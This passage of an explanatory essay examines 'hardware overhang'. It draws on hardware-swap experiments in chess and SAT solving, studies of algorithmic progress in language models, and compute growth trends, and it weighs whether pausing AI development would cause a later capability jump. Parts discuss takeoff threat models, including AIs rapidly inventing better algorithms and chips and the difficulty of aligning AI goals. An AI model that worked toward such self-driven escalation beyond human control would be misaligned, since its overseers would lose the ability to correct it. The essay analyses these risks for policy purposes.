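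The same pattern appears outside chess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used real old hardware, a 1999 PC with a Pentium III processor. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems:

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on a 2019 computer |
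|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver on the old computer narrowly beat the best old solver on the new one, by 106 problems to 93. Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, despite twenty years of hardware progress. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the old one, as one would expect if it had been designed for modern machines. The comparison somewhat favors the old computer, because Fichte and colleagues avoided the largest modern problems, which it could not have handled.

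### A surplus without a jump

Chess programs improved steadily even though the hardware was about ten years ahead of the software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018 and finds that the largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of ordinary progress. Part of that jump came from the list's organisers switching to faster computers just as a strong new program appeared.

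*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found similarly steady progress in SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of it from hardware, and Go programs had gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year. Across the domains, the gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. They mostly came in small steps, so progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

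A large hardware surplus can exist for years without causing a jump in performance. Desktop computers in the 1990s were powerful enough for champion-level chess, but the software to use that power came in many small improvements. Experiments that swap programs and computers measure how big the surplus was, but they don't show whether the missing software for some other task will arrive all at once.

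Chess may also be a misleading example. One commenter told Christiano that people study chess because it has a long, consistent record, which a problem solved by one breakthrough would lack. Grace has a related concern that researchers tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast. The steady progress in chess is therefore weak evidence about AI in general, though it refutes the idea that surplus hardware always produces a jump.

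### Why neural networks are different

Modern AI consists of neural networks, which run poorly on old machines. Neural networks perform the same arithmetic on huge arrays of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do much better than the general-purpose chips in old PCs. The network also has to fit in memory, and older 32-bit processors can use only 4 gigabytes. Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess program, would reach a rating of about 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needs only half as much compute to reach the same rating. Hippke concluded that if human-level AI depends on special hardware, older computers will not count towards the overhang.

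Training a neural network on an old computer is harder than running one. Another of Christiano's commenters described KataGo, a neural Go program that plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. An old computer might run a small trained network well, but people needed modern hardware to train it.

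For language models, researchers therefore keep the training budget small instead of using an old computer, and measure how much compute newer methods save.

### Do the savings need large machines?

Estimates of software progress usually come from comparing models that developers have already released. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts the current rate at about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. But newer models are usually larger as well as better designed, so these comparisons don't show whether the newer methods would have helped on an old compute budget.

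Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced, and removed later refinements from the Transformer to measure what each contributed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100, whereas an estimate from historical models had given 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

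Much of the difference comes from how the two designs respond to extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's prediction error, 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove, C is the training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder.

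Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two, whose effects depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. If this is right, estimates of the returns to software research include gains attributed to research that came partly from larger training runs.

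The total is very uncertain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can put it anywhere between 485 and 35,860. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is firmer, because it appears within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Other improvements help less as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. The best ones made training 1.4 times as fast as the standard method in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. Small models can also gain a lot from software. According to *Aster* (2026), the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train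 a small language model to a fixed standard on eight GPUs, fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds. This is a 28-fold speedup on the same hardware, though contestants tune their programs for this one target and part of the gain comes from using the chips more fully.

The closest equivalent of the chess swaps is in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. That much computation was available even in 2017. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments for the original Transformer paper used four times as much. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they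 reduced it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. So there was a surplus in small training runs too, but it came mostly from data. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may help large models less, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that software mattered most for small models. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold in about two years.

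The two findings can both be true if small models get part of their ability from large ones. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Such a model could run on a small old machine, but its makers would first have needed a big machine to train the larger model. A test that counts only the small model's compute therefore overstates how early anyone could have built it.

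### Finding the software late

Discovering a new method usually takes much less compute than exploiting it. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimated the compute behind the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or on eight modern GPUs. The estimates exclude failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among improvements that took significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year.

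If a method's advantage grows with scale, discovering it later has a bigger effect. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes this point. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, its arrival would have been a much larger jump. The 2010 argument understates the effect of delay in this respect, because it counts the extra hardware but not the new method's greater advantage on that hardware.

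But the growing advantage also makes a long delay less likely. Forethought argues that by 2026 even a badly built Transformer would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers would almost certainly have noticed. A long delay followed by a large jump would require an idea that shows little benefit until nearly complete, even with abundant compute. Nobody can check for such an idea by running new software on old computers, because the test requires the finished software.

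## The historical record and the dispute over pausing AI

AI has already had one period when people could afford far more hardware than they used for it. In 2010, a large company could have built a much bigger machine for training neural networks than any that existed, but hardly anyone expected the results to be worth the cost. GPUs were already on the market for video games. Over the next few years, neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech, and developers started spending more on hardware.

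### Using up the surplus

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or about 1.5 billion-fold over fifteen years. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of this growth. Even if computing power per dollar had doubled every year, it would have grown 33,000-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 50,000. Most of the growth came from building larger supercomputers. The biggest now contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

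So if an overhang means room to scale up training, as Stein-Perlman proposed, there was an enormous one in 2010. Developers took fifteen years to use it because the results of each training run had to justify the cost of a larger one, and nobody would have paid a billion dollars in 2012 for a network that labelled photographs. The surplus was also mostly money and factory capacity, so developers still had to order chips, wait for them and find a site with enough electricity. The 2010 argument assumes that a project can immediately use all the hardware it can afford, but a machine of the size developers now use takes a long time to build.

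The surplus has been shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown only 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The share of that total used by the largest training runs has therefore roughly doubled each year, though longer runs account for some of the increase. A share cannot keep doubling, so growth in training compute must eventually slow to match growth in the chip supply.

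The closest thing to a sudden rush came in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual companies have expanded faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

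Even when much of the technology industry decided at about the same time that AI was worth paying for, the supply of new hardware grew sixfold in a year, which is very fast but far short of a thousandfold surplus on the first day. The comparison is limited because developers in 2023 needed chips that factories had yet to make, while a human-level AI finished today could start on the machines those developers have since built.

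### Whether hardware now lies idle

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how much text Nvidia's newest chips could generate with how much people want. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model if the requests were short. They could generate only 500 million with the very long requests typical of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), because these put much more strain on both memory and computation. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

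There was probably some spare capacity at the end of 2025, except for long requests. But demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold margin would disappear in eighteen months. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that a shortage was near or had already begun, noting that Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy times. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply.

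Newer hardware helps agents more than its raw speed suggests. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI used an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period, so counting operations per second may understate how many more agents the world could run after a delay, though 4.6-fold growth is still well short of tenfold.

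Companies seem to be using AI hardware about as fast as they can install it, without leaving a large stock of unused machines. There could still be an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because the owner of a busy data centre can switch to another program, and will if it earns more. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so a company with a human-level AI could try to outbid the present users for it.

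Buying much more hardware would be harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. A sudden expansion would therefore have to rely mostly on machines already being used for something else.

### Delays in other technologies

If progress can leap after a pause because its inputs kept improving, other industries should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. To count as an example, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then fast growth back to the old trend because of better inputs.

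The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car powered by a jet engine, a technology developed for aircraft in the meantime, broke the record. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the earlier trend. Even this case depends on how one draws the trend. In its separate history of the record, AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of progress when it measured against a single straight line, but four jumps worth 12 to 25 years when it divided the history into several lines.

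Building record-breaking cars is also a hobby, so nobody had a strong reason to use jet engines as soon as they existed. AI companies, however, would have every reason to use better chips as soon as a ban ended.

Optical cables fit the expected curve better, since their capacity rose, stalled and then caught up with its earlier trend. But AI Impacts excluded the case because the stall had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cable needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. The stall is a poor precedent for a ban, but it resembles the delay that Shulman and Sandberg described, in which the missing ingredient is an idea. The later leap came from the new design, though, and there is no sign that surplus inputs made it larger.

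Prohibition in the United States is the clearest case of a ban that lawmakers later reversed. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but there are no good figures for production costs. AI Impacts also mentions nuclear power, whose advocates hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to their 1960s level, about a tenth of today's. They do not expect costs to fall to the level they would have reached by now if the 1960s trend had continued.

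AI Impacts concluded that overhang is uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. The evidence doesn't rule overhang out. Outside forces rarely stop a technology for years, so hundreds of graphs may contain only a few real tests of it.

The study offers several reasons why leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and skilled people also leave a banned field, and the people are slow to return. A ban can also slow the development of inputs if the banned field is a large part of their market. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for some other chips.

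A commenter on AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The difference is real, but how much cheaper compute gets depends on what the pause covers. Chip orders would collapse if the pause stopped people from using AI, but if it only stopped developers from training larger models, demand for running existing ones might keep chip factories producing for years.

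### The argument against a pause

The policy argument is the 2010 argument with a rule, instead of a missing idea, holding back AI while hardware improves. Suppose a ban on larger training runs lasts five years. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, total computing power will be 64 times as large at the end. If orders collapse and the only gain is that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the same budget will buy 5.7 times as much. Training compute was growing fivefold a year before the ban, so developers could recover between one and 2.6 years of that growth almost as soon as the ban ended.

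Software would add to this, because researchers could keep looking for better methods during the ban. Many of the improvements Barnett catalogued needed only small experiments. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every 8.4 months, and chip growth also continued, the leap would be worth about three and a half years of earlier progress. AI would still be less advanced than it would have been without the ban. The danger is that several years of change would arrive together, leaving researchers little time with each new level of ability and society little time to adapt.

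A government can lift a pause in stages, letting training runs grow by a fixed factor each year, whereas nobody can schedule the arrival of a missing idea. But developers leaving a pause would already know how to use the extra hardware, because they could scale up methods that had already worked. That makes some leap more likely than it was in the 2010 argument, and also easier to foresee.

### OpenAI's statement and its chip plans

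The best-known version of the argument is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that short timelines seemed more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment. Altman also suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. Such a limit would itself create room for a later leap if chip production continued as before.

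A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that more chips would increase the overhang Altman had warned about. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the full sum, but calculated that one per cent of it would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment. OpenAI has since tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025.

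Larger training runs free more hardware when they end, so the number of copies of the trained model that can run on the first day rises even if no chip is ever idle. This counts against the defense that the plan prevents chips from piling up by putting them straight into use.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* combines both effects. Ability in the model is the sum of three logarithms:

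log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If developers reach it by spending more, they have made less progress on software, and more of the easy software improvements are left for the AIs to find. Spending also determines how many AIs there are. A hundredfold increase in spending pays for a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, and the training hardware can run ten times as many copies. In the takeoff model, research output is assumed to grow with the square root of the number of copies, so the AIs find improvements about three times as fast.

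In the model, when investment approached its ceiling three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff roughly doubled. Pausing software research had a similar effect. The model therefore supports part of the case against a pause, but it also supports Lovely's complaint, because its numbers are largely arbitrary and its author, who spent 33 hours on it, warned that it might be wrong in important ways. A commenter added that the ceiling on investment keeps rising as the world makes more chips, so the model probably undervalues early spending.

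### Replies to the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in an online answer published with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might still be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and a thousand faster AIs could follow soon after. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also point to the hardware that becomes available after training, and regard Altman's chip plans as proof that the overhang argument was an excuse.

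If they are right about thresholds, hurrying AI development does not lead to a gentle takeoff and so loses its main benefit. A late takeoff could still be faster than an early one, however.

Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers intend, and Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection is that they do not see how building stronger AIs sooner would solve this. Some of the work has to be done in sequence, so it needs time more than it needs new models. OpenAI's statement disagrees, saying that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. On the figures above, a five-year pause gives safety researchers five extra years and then compresses at most three and a half years of progress. That is a bad trade only if time with the newest models is worth considerably more than time without them, which may be true if the hardest problems appear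 only in AIs close to human level.

A pause could also cover hardware, which would reduce the surplus directly. Sandberg raised the idea of slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. The industry is now concentrated enough to make limits at least easier to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But if software research continued, existing chips would still become more useful every year.

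Cheaper hardware also makes a long pause harder to maintain, because more groups could afford to break it. If computing costs halve every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $180 million in five years and $31 million in ten. Another commenter on AI Impacts' blog pointed out that once one group had trained a dangerous model, anyone with its parameters could run many copies of it.

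Hardware would also get cheaper without a pause, probably at a faster rate. Dangerous abilities also spread through models that anyone can download. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these was only six or seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The particular risk of a pause is that everyone who obeyed it would have only older AI to defend against someone who did not.

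Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI announced that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents now did much of the troubleshooting. Anyone designing a pause would have to decide whether existing models may keep doing AI research. If so, software could improve faster during the pause than it would with human researchers alone, and the jump in capabilities when the pause ended would be larger.
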